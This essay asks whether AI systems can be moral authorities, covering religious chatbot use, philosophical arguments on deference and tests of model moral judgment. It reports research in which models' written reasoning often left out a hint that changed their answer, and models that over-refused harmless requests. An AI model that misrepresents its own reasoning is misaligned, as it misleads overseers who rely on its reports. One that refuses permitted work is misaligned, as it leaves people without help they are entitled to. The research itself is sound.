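When the Delphi site opened, a visitor who asked whether to have an abortion could get the reply "Delphi says: you should", according to The New York Times' *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021). After complaints, the researchers changed "says" to "speculates" and added a warning not to use the answers as advice. Yejin Choi, who led the work, told GeekWire that it was irrational to see Delphi as a new authority, since people make moral judgments all the time without becoming authorities over one another. She was right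 that being able to make moral judgments doesn't confer authority. But a critic, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, expected many visitors to see "Delphi says" and assume the system had moral authority, whatever the disclaimers. Naming it after the most famous oracle in the ancient world probably made that more likely.

### Believers and chatbots

Other developers have offered chatbots as spiritual guides, or even as gods, and millions of people have used them. Catholic.com put an AI "priest" online in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash. At a spiritual fair in Los Angeles, the journalist Sam Kestenbaum met people who use ChatGPT to contact spirits. Keen (2026) reports in *An AI Communion of Saints* that they think the spirits were always there and that a chatbot, which they do not believe is alive, reaches them faster than a Ouija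 board. These users claim privileged access for themselves and treat the chatbot as a tool.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two American surveys in which religious people took questions of right and wrong to chatbots. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and questioned 348 people in March 2025 and another 347 in September, with samples balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants said how religious they were, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

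People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with how religious people considered themselves was 0.21 in March and 0.27 in September. These correlations are modest, and religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. After adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics, each additional point on the religious practice scale was associated with a score 0.3 points higher on the chatbot scale in both surveys.

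The best explanation Zheng and colleagues found for the link was a general habit of asking for moral advice. Religious participants also turned more often to sources that had nothing to do with AI or religion. Taken alone, this habit accounted for 81 per cent of the link in March and 66 per cent in September. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities explained a smaller part, and believing that morality is objective explained almost none.

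The surveys cannot show that religion causes any of this, because they measured everything at the same time. People may have come to trust chatbots as authorities because they already used them a lot. Participants who tend to pick high numbers on every scale would also strengthen the pattern. In the September survey, religious practice no longer clearly predicted seeing chatbots as authorities once the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. The participants were all Americans recruited online, and those who ask chatbots for advice may not follow it. The safest reading is that religious people who consult chatbots are mostly adding them to the advisers they already have.

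### Does mystery make an oracle?

The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that people credit AI with authority partly because they cannot see how it works. They compare AI to older oracles. A person who consults the Ram Shalaka puts a finger on a random square in a grid of 225, and a fixed counting procedure picks out a verse of Hindu scripture. Some Christians have similarly opened the Bible at random for guidance. Chance makes the answer seem disinterested, and nobody can explain how it produces a fitting reply. Keane and Tewari point out that even the designers of AI systems cannot fully trace how the systems arrive at an answer. Engineers can inspect the billions of numbers inside a chatbot, but this does not explain its answers the way finding a cheating priest behind one of Fontenelle's statues would have explained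 an oracle's.

This is an argument from analogy, and at least one experiment fits it poorly. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations without an explanation moved people's moral judgments less than recommendations with reasons, which had about as much influence as pressure from other people. So mystery alone does not seem to be what makes AI most persuasive. Keane and Tewari could reply that the same hidden process produces the explanation, which users may mistake for a record of how the system reached its answer. But readers can judge an argument on its merits wherever it came from, and they are not deferring to anybody if a good argument persuades them.

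### What the makers and the pope say

The heads of AI companies do not say that they are building a moral authority. In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models. In *OpenAI's Altman*, Berkowitz (2026) read this as a veiled attack on Anthropic, a rival that had been consulting religious scholars. In 2025, Altman had said that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026).

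Averaging works less well for moral views than for heights or incomes. If half of humanity thinks that helping a dying patient to end her life is murder and the other half thinks it is mercy, the average is a view that neither half holds. Someone also has to choose how much weight each view gets. Keane adds, in the same article, that a company which treats religions as sets of moral rules will favour the scriptural ones, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and distort those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

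In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present stage of AI development. It does so because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, a warning that few prophets gave about themselves. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the constitution makes the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority and ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. These provisions determine who controls the model but do not establish what is right. A user who treats Claude as a moral expert is still relying indirectly on one company's decisions about how to train it.

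Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah acknowledged the limits of his own field in May 2026, when he told an audience at the Vatican, "These are not questions a lab can answer." He was speaking at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. In January Leo had warned people against relying on AI as an oracle, and a 2025 Vatican document had cautioned against putting something of human making in the place of God. The pope is not a disinterested critic, since the Church claims special moral authority for him. But the Church bases that claim on a promise of divine help, and no AI company claims such help for its product, so an AI system could earn deference on moral questions only by being right more often than the people who consult it.

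### Deferring to a better judge

A simple argument supports deferring completely to a more accurate judge. Suppose an AI system answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, its user answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of them. If the user always follows the system, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, picked at random, she gets 80.

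Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the view that an AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons *AI preemptionism*, and rejects it. A system with a fine record may still have missed something the user knows. It rarely gives visible signs of doubt, as a hesitant doctor would, and if it supplies no reasons, a user who gives up her own has none left. Lange prefers a *total evidence* account, on which the user adds the system's answer to her other reasons and gives it a great deal of weight. She should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but hold back or reconsider in any of four situations:

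- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or of repeated mistakes;
- a human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees;
- she has a reason that the system may well not have considered.

With these exceptions, the account is closer to complete deference than its name suggests. Lange writes about fields such as medicine, where a biopsy can show whether the system read a scan correctly, and he thinks few current systems qualify even there. On a disputed moral question, nobody has validated a system in a way both sides accept, and some thoughtful people will disagree with any answer it gives, so under his conditions it can be an adviser at most.

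That caution can make people miss the moral corrections they need most, if they defer only to judges who agree with respectable opinion. A system that condemned slavery in 1700, for example, would have been worth deferring to, but many of its users would have reported its answer as an error.

The American philosopher David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) implies that an AI system would not be entitled to rule even if it really did know better. Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*, and he answers anyone who takes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know more than others about what ought to be done. But he holds that political power must be justifiable to every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every reasonable one, and that qualified people will disagree about who the experts are.

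Estlund rejects the fifth premise of the case for compulsion, the step from knowing the truth to enforcing it. His objection depends heavily on who counts as qualified, because a persecutor would say that no heretic does. Superior knowledge also does sometimes seem to help give a person authority. In one of Estlund's examples, a flight attendant gives orders to passengers after a crash, and a passenger who refused to help the injured would be doing wrong. But the attendant has to act at once, for a purpose that nobody on the plane disputes, whereas legislatures usually have time to argue and often disagree about what they should be trying to achieve.

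### A law on assisted dying

Suppose a legislature asks an AI system whether doctors may help terminally ill adults die at their own request. The answer is yes, and the legislature legalizes the practice because most members trust the system's moral judgment. Every doctor must now either help such patients die or refer them to a colleague who will. A minority, including some doctors, believes that helping a patient die is killing and that the system is wrong.

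The legislature's vote partly answers Estlund's question, because the law gets its authority from that vote. The law would be just as valid if the members had consulted an astrologer. But they would have had a poor reason for overriding the minority, and the early modern arguments help in judging whether an AI's verdict is a better reason.

Castellio would notice that people write books on both sides of the question, and that nobody can undo a death. He has a strong case against punishing anyone who says the system is wrong, but a weaker one against the law itself, because a patient who spends their last weeks in agony while the legislature waits for certainty cannot get those weeks back either. The legislature also cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because the existing law imposes one side's view too.

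Spinoza's argument that people cannot hand over their judgment applies fully to the objecting doctor. The legislature can make her refer a patient but cannot make her agree, and it should let her publish her reasons. His argument gives her little else, because he would expect her to comply in the meantime. His distinction between prophets and teachers is more useful. If the AI system supplies an argument that legislators can follow for themselves, they can debate it without relying on the system. Legislators who have only the system's verdict are asking the minority to accept it on faith.

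Most of Locke's arguments for toleration fail against a rule that legislatures should enact the verdicts of the most accurate AI system. His argument that force cannot produce sincere belief does not apply to a law on assisted dying, which governs conduct and can work even on people who think it mistaken. Life comes first on his list of civil interests, so he would have let the legislature decide, though he would probably have disliked a decision to permit assisted dying, since he thought that people belong to God and may not destroy themselves. His remark that every church is orthodox to itself still applies, because the rule is useless until someone settles which system is the most accurate.

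Bayle's argument that every church would claim a right granted to the true one applies for the same reason. A neighbouring legislature that trusts a different system could claim the same right to ban assisted dying and imprison the doctors who provide it. Bayle also held, as Newman later did, that it is wrong to act against a sincere conscience, even a mistaken one, so a doctor who believes assisted dying is murder would do wrong by providing it. This is a good reason to excuse her from taking part, and perhaps from making the referral. It does not entitle her to block patients whose consciences differ from hers, and excusing doctors causes hardship where every doctor within reach objects.

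These arguments were against force, so they don't count against asking a chatbot for moral advice. A person who asks freely can ignore the reply. Force becomes involved when a legislature votes to make such advice law.

The stakes also differ. Augustine could justify almost any penalty by comparing it with eternal fire, but a legislature that is not trying to save souls cannot. Legislators who think that nobody's salvation depends on the law may greatly underestimate how hard the order to refer a patient is on a Catholic doctor who thinks that hers does.

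The two churches in Locke's Constantinople had no judge they both trusted, but people on both sides of the assisted dying dispute may use the same chatbot every day. They might both accept its summary of how often dying patients change their minds without accepting its answer on whether it is right to help them die. If its answers shift with the wording of the question, as Delphi's did, people on each side may even think its answers support their view. Relying on one system would also spread any mistake it makes to everyone at once, whereas Locke's princes made different mistakes.

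Neither of Locke's churches could show the other that its source was reliable, and a test like Croesus's could not check a revelation about how to live. An AI system is easier to examine. People can ask it thousands of moral questions, change one detail at a time and compare the answers, and the minority can do this just as well as the majority. If such tests could show that a system judges moral questions well, the objecting doctor could still ask what gave it authority over her, but she could no longer say that she had only the majority's word that it was reliable.

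## Whether AI moral judgment can be checked better than revelation

The doctor who objects to assisted dying can put thousands of moral questions to the AI system her legislature consulted. The system can pass one kind of test and fail another, so what she learns depends on which tests she runs. At least eight tests apply to a source of moral advice, and outsiders can run more of them on some sources than on others.

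| Test | Prophet | Church | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy: are claims about ordinary facts true? | Only if he makes some | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatability: does the same question get the same answer? | Hardly | Partly, from its records | Yes |
| Consistency: does the answer survive irrelevant changes of wording? | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Quality of reasons: are the stated reasons good ones? | Only if he gives any | Yes | Yes |
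| Faithfulness: did those reasons produce the answer? | No | Partly, from its archives | Partly |
| Origins: can outsiders see how the source came to judge as it does? | Hardly | Partly | Partly, if the developer allows it |
| Independent agreement: do judges with different weaknesses agree? | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| Moral truth: are the answers right? | No agreed test | No agreed test | No agreed test |

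Anyone can ask an AI model the same moral question many times, changing one irrelevant detail each time, in new conversations that contain no trace of earlier ones. Claims of revelation could not be tested this way. Croesus could check whether the oracle at Delphi knew what he was cooking, but nobody could have asked the Quaker James Nayler one question a thousand times in slightly different words, and he would have remembered his earlier answers anyway. A church allows more tests because it keeps records. Historians can compare a pope's ruling with earlier ones, read the arguments for it and count the votes at a council, but they cannot make the council vote again on the same question with one irrelevant detail changed.

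### Facts, repetition and rewording

Many moral questions depend partly on facts, and the doctor can check those. For example, she can compare a model's figures on how often dying patients change their minds with published studies. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, the American philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes two kinds of moral deference. In *impure* moral deference, a person relies on someone else's knowledge of the facts, as when a student believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst because the professor knows what each of them did. In *pure* moral deference, a person relies on someone else's better moral judgment. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife says so, though he has all the information she has. A model's good record on facts can justify only impure deference,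 and treating it as proof of good moral judgment would repeat Croesus's mistake.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so testers ask the same question many times and tally the answers. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, treats consistent answers as a minimum requirement. Calvin would also have met that requirement, so consistency alone doesn't show that a moral judgment is correct.

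Changes in wording have caused more trouble. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so the models' advice could flip when the question asked about the opposite choice. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news page, describes another experiment in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

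Other results are more encouraging. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared six models with human participants on short written cases. The models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics, but several did worse once the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. That study used only twelve cases. Lazar, who worked on it, describes a later study of 1,000 cases in which added noise barely affected which morally relevant features the models identified.

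The later study is compatible with Shaw's because it measured whether models still listed the relevant features, while Shaw and colleagues measured the judgments. A model might list a patient's pain in both versions of a case and still reach a different verdict when the second version mentions that the nurse has had a bad day. People are inconsistent too. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the evidence, finds several reasons to distrust human judgment. But human inconsistency is harder to detect, because a person who hears the second version of a question usually remembers the first.

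Lazar's group has also tested whether a model's preferences are coherent. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each rung contains more of whatever makes the statement worth choosing. An invented example would run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Each model then chose between every rung and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If its preferences are coherent, higher rungs should win more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant scored 10 per cent. Lazar had expected better, and suspects that models are less coherent on subjects far from those developers trained them to handle.

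A model that failed these tests badly would be a poor adviser, because its advice would depend on incidental differences in phrasing. But a model could pass them all and still be consistently wrong, just as Beza, who defended the burning of Servetus, would have condemned the same heretic every time he was asked.

### Reasons that sound good

Spinoza's geometry teacher does not need her pupils to trust her, because they can follow the proof themselves. An AI model that gives good reasons for its moral judgments is more like this teacher than like a prophet.

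In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a professional philosopher's column in the New York Times. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and a popular preacher would also score well on them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that fluent, coherent language gives people the impression of an understanding mind, much as they see faces in clouds.

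*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relied on specialists instead. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion by importance. One criterion might be whether an answer considers a particular person's interests. An AI model then did the marking, mainly of the *thinking trace*, the working that a model writes out before its answer. On average, the traces met 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 per cent of those about how conflicting considerations bear on each other. Models that were better at mathematics or programming did not do noticeably better.

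The benchmark does not reward a particular conclusion. As a check, two groups of experts wrote careful arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, and their average scores were nearly identical, at 0.53 and 0.55. This makes the benchmark a fair test of reasoning, but it also means that a high score is no evidence that the answer is right, since a good essay for burning Servetus might have scored as well as a good essay against it.

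Zhu and Lazar think the models' low scores were partly due to flaws in the philosophers' criteria. They asked models to write criteria for a dilemma, as the philosophers had, and checked how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89 per cent, although their ordinary answers had met only 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

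This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points when it wrote a list, almost as many as one of the leading models, but its ordinary answers met only 54.4 per cent. A long list of considerations can cover most of what matters without resolving the dilemma. AI models also did most of the work of correcting the examiners, since one proposed the rewritten criteria, a second reviewed them and a third marked the answers. If all three are biased towards the same kind of answer, the new scores will be too high.

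### Whether the reasons are the real ones

A judge may write that he convicted a man on the evidence when he really did so out of dislike, and others may find it hard to tell. Augustine had the same difficulty with Donatists he suspected of bad faith. Researchers can better check the reasons an AI model gives because they can change one thing and run the model again.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and looked for cases in which a model switched its answer to match, evidently because of the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The questions were mostly academic, and newer models have replaced both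 of these. Still, a reader who relied on either model's stated reasons would often have missed what changed its answer.

*MoReBench* compared thinking traces with final answers and found that, with scores adjusted for length, models with better traces tended to give better answers. The correlation was 0.47, but chance alone would produce one at least that strong 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the traces produced the answers. For the commercial models, the researchers usually had only summaries of the traces.

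Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a fuller set of tests in Nature in 2026. According to UAB Reporter, they distinguish moral *performance*, giving appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Models' training data already includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so the researchers want new cases, including some that push a model toward the answer it has learned people like. They also want testers to vary each case systematically. A model's answer should depend on whether a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but not on whether the lie is told in spring or summer. Joshua May, a co-author, does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

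Such tests could show that a model responds to some considerations and ignores others, but the testers must first decide which ones matter. They can easily rule out the season as irrelevant, but the two sides in the assisted dying dispute disagree about whether a patient's own wish to die changes the morality of helping her.

### How the source was made

A prophet cannot show anyone where his revelation came from, but a church can publish the minutes of its councils, and historians such as Tierney can trace its doctrines through medieval texts. AI developers hold more complete records than either, including the training data, the instructions to the people or programs that graded the model's answers, and every number inside the finished model. But outsiders usually see only what the developers publish, and even the developers cannot yet work out most of a model's judgments by inspecting those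 numbers.

The information that companies do publish can still help explain a model's behaviour. Lazar and two colleagues collected requests for help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when doing so would harm nobody, along with other requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar blames OpenAI's published rules for its models, which he thinks make them too obedient to authority of any kind. He has not proved the connection, but others can look for it by reading the rules and repeating the experiment.

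### The missing answer key

All these tests leave open whether a model's moral answers are true. McGrath has argued since 2008 that people face this difficulty with any supposed moral expert. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To treat someone as an expert, a person needs a reason to think the expert's judgments are more reliable than her own.
2. In most fields, an independent check can supply this reason. People can compare two weather forecasts by going outside, and two cobblers by wearing their shoes.
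3. To find out which of two moral judges is right, a person has to use her own moral judgment.
4. She will therefore tend to credit people who already agree with her, and if her judgment is bad she will choose bad experts.
5. So people are seldom in a position to identify a moral expert, even if there are some.

McGrath's point is about *calibration*, which means checking a judge against answers that people already know to be correct. She does not conclude that there is no moral truth or that nobody knows it. McGrath (2023), a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, even allows that deferring to another person on a moral question can be reasonable.

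A model's moral judgment can be checked on easy questions. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing a child for fun is wrong, so a model that denied this would fail. But people need a moral expert for hard questions, and success on easy ones is limited evidence of competence on those. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that most evaluations compare models' answers with a supposedly correct one, although reasonable people disagree about what it is. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group MINT Lab, adds that benchmarks reach different conclusions about the same technology because they define moral competence differently.

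Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that people can often tell who is less reliable without knowing the right answers. Many defenders of American slavery relied on false beliefs about race, and many had a financial stake in the trade. McGrath accepted that abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests had skewed their opponents' judgment. The same method works on AI. If a model gave milder answers about its own maker's conduct than about the same conduct by other companies, users would have reason to distrust it on that subject, whatever the right answer was. This reply succeeds, but the method mostly identifies bad judges, and two careful, well-informed and disinterested people can still disagree about assisted dying.

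McGrath herself suggests another reply, based on a track record of persuasion. If I have disagreed with a friend many times and usually come to agree with her after reflection, I have some reason to think she is right about our current disagreement. A user could keep such a record with a chatbot. But Augustine offered this kind of evidence when he reported that former Donatists were thankful. The record is only as reliable as whatever changed the person's mind, and a persuasive chatbot could win over a user who was right to begin with.

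McGrath also concedes that we get some feedback on moral judgments. Unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust, and an adviser whose clients' lives keep going wrong is probably giving bad advice. This check works best for everyday advice about friends and families, and less well where the victims cannot complain or where people disagree about what counts as a life going well. For example, Augustine's home town seemed content after the emperor's laws had made it Catholic, so its mood would not have suggested that the laws were unjust.

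In the podcast, Pierson mentions that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, were early to oppose slavery and defend women's rights. McGrath agrees that this record counts in their favour if it compares well with those of other schools. But people judge these records by today's moral views. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory. If he is right, choosing between a utilitarian expert and a Kantian one requires some view about which theory is correct, which is the kind of question people wanted an expert to answer.

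The most radical reply is that McGrath asks for too much. Nobody has an independent check on their own moral judgment either, and Alston pointed out that nobody has one on their senses. That is a good reason for the doctor to keep trusting her conscience, but it gives her no reason to trust the legislature's machine over it.

### Seventeen million lines

A mathematical proof can be checked completely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without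 a break. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

To accept the proof, mathematicians had to trust the checking program, confirm that the statement it checked was the one Riemann made, and accept the axioms. Nobody proves the axioms, but mathematicians who disagree about prime numbers normally share them. The proof would be just as good if Claude had found it in a dream, so mathematicians did not need to know whether Claude is usually right or whether it had reported its real reasons.

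A computer could check a moral argument in the same way, up to a point. Someone could write in Lean that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, that assisted dying kills an innocent person, and that assisted dying is therefore wrong. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows. It would also accept an argument that assisted dying is not wrong because people may always authorize their own deaths, and it would accept Locke's example about property and injustice.

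A moral premise might be as obvious as an axiom and still not settle a dispute. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips, 2020), a review of McGrath's book, quotes McGrath's contrast between "1+1=2" and "slavery is unjust". Countless people have understood the second claim and thought it false, while hardly anyone has done so with the first. Phillips replies that other moral claims are better candidates for obvious premises, such as the claim that an action's causing pain is a reason not to do it. He is probably right that more people have always accepted this claim. But both sides of the assisted dying dispute already accept it, and it does not tell them how much weight to give the pain.

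### Five judges

Without a proof, people often look for agreement. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how powerful it can be. Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
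- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single judge. If they share their mistakes on half the questions and err independently on the rest, and each is 70 per cent accurate on both halves, the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time.

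Five AI models from five companies are probably only partly independent of one another. Their developers train them on much of the same internet text and then adjust them towards answers that people like. Their agreement about assisted dying is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people who reached the same view from very different starting points. The four hundred prophets whom Micaiah contradicted also agreed with one another. Catholic bishops around the world taught the same thing about contraception, but they had learned it from the same Church.

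The calculation also assumes that each judge is right more often than not. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right 32 per cent of the time. Most educated Europeans in 1553 thought a magistrate could rightly execute a heretic, so asking more of them would have made a wrong answer more likely. Nobody can tell whether judges are right more often than not on a disputed moral question without the answer key that McGrath says is missing.

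Developers could make models more independent of one another by training them on texts from different traditions and periods, which no church council could do with its bishops. They could then measure how often the models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. If shared mistakes were rare, there would be more reason to take the models' agreement seriously, though models that err independently about chemistry may still share moral errors.

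An AI model differs most clearly from revelation in that it can be tested repeatedly. The doctor can check whether the model's answer changes with the order of the words or when the patient is rich or foreign. She can also look for influences that its stated reasons leave out, and her opponents can repeat every experiment themselves. Neither Nayler's followers nor his judges could test his claims this way. The quality of the stated reasons distinguishes a model from a prophet who gives none, but not from a church with good theologians. If the model passes every test, the doctor will have good grounds to take its arguments seriously and rely on its facts, but she will still have to decide for herself whether helping a patient die is killing or mercy.
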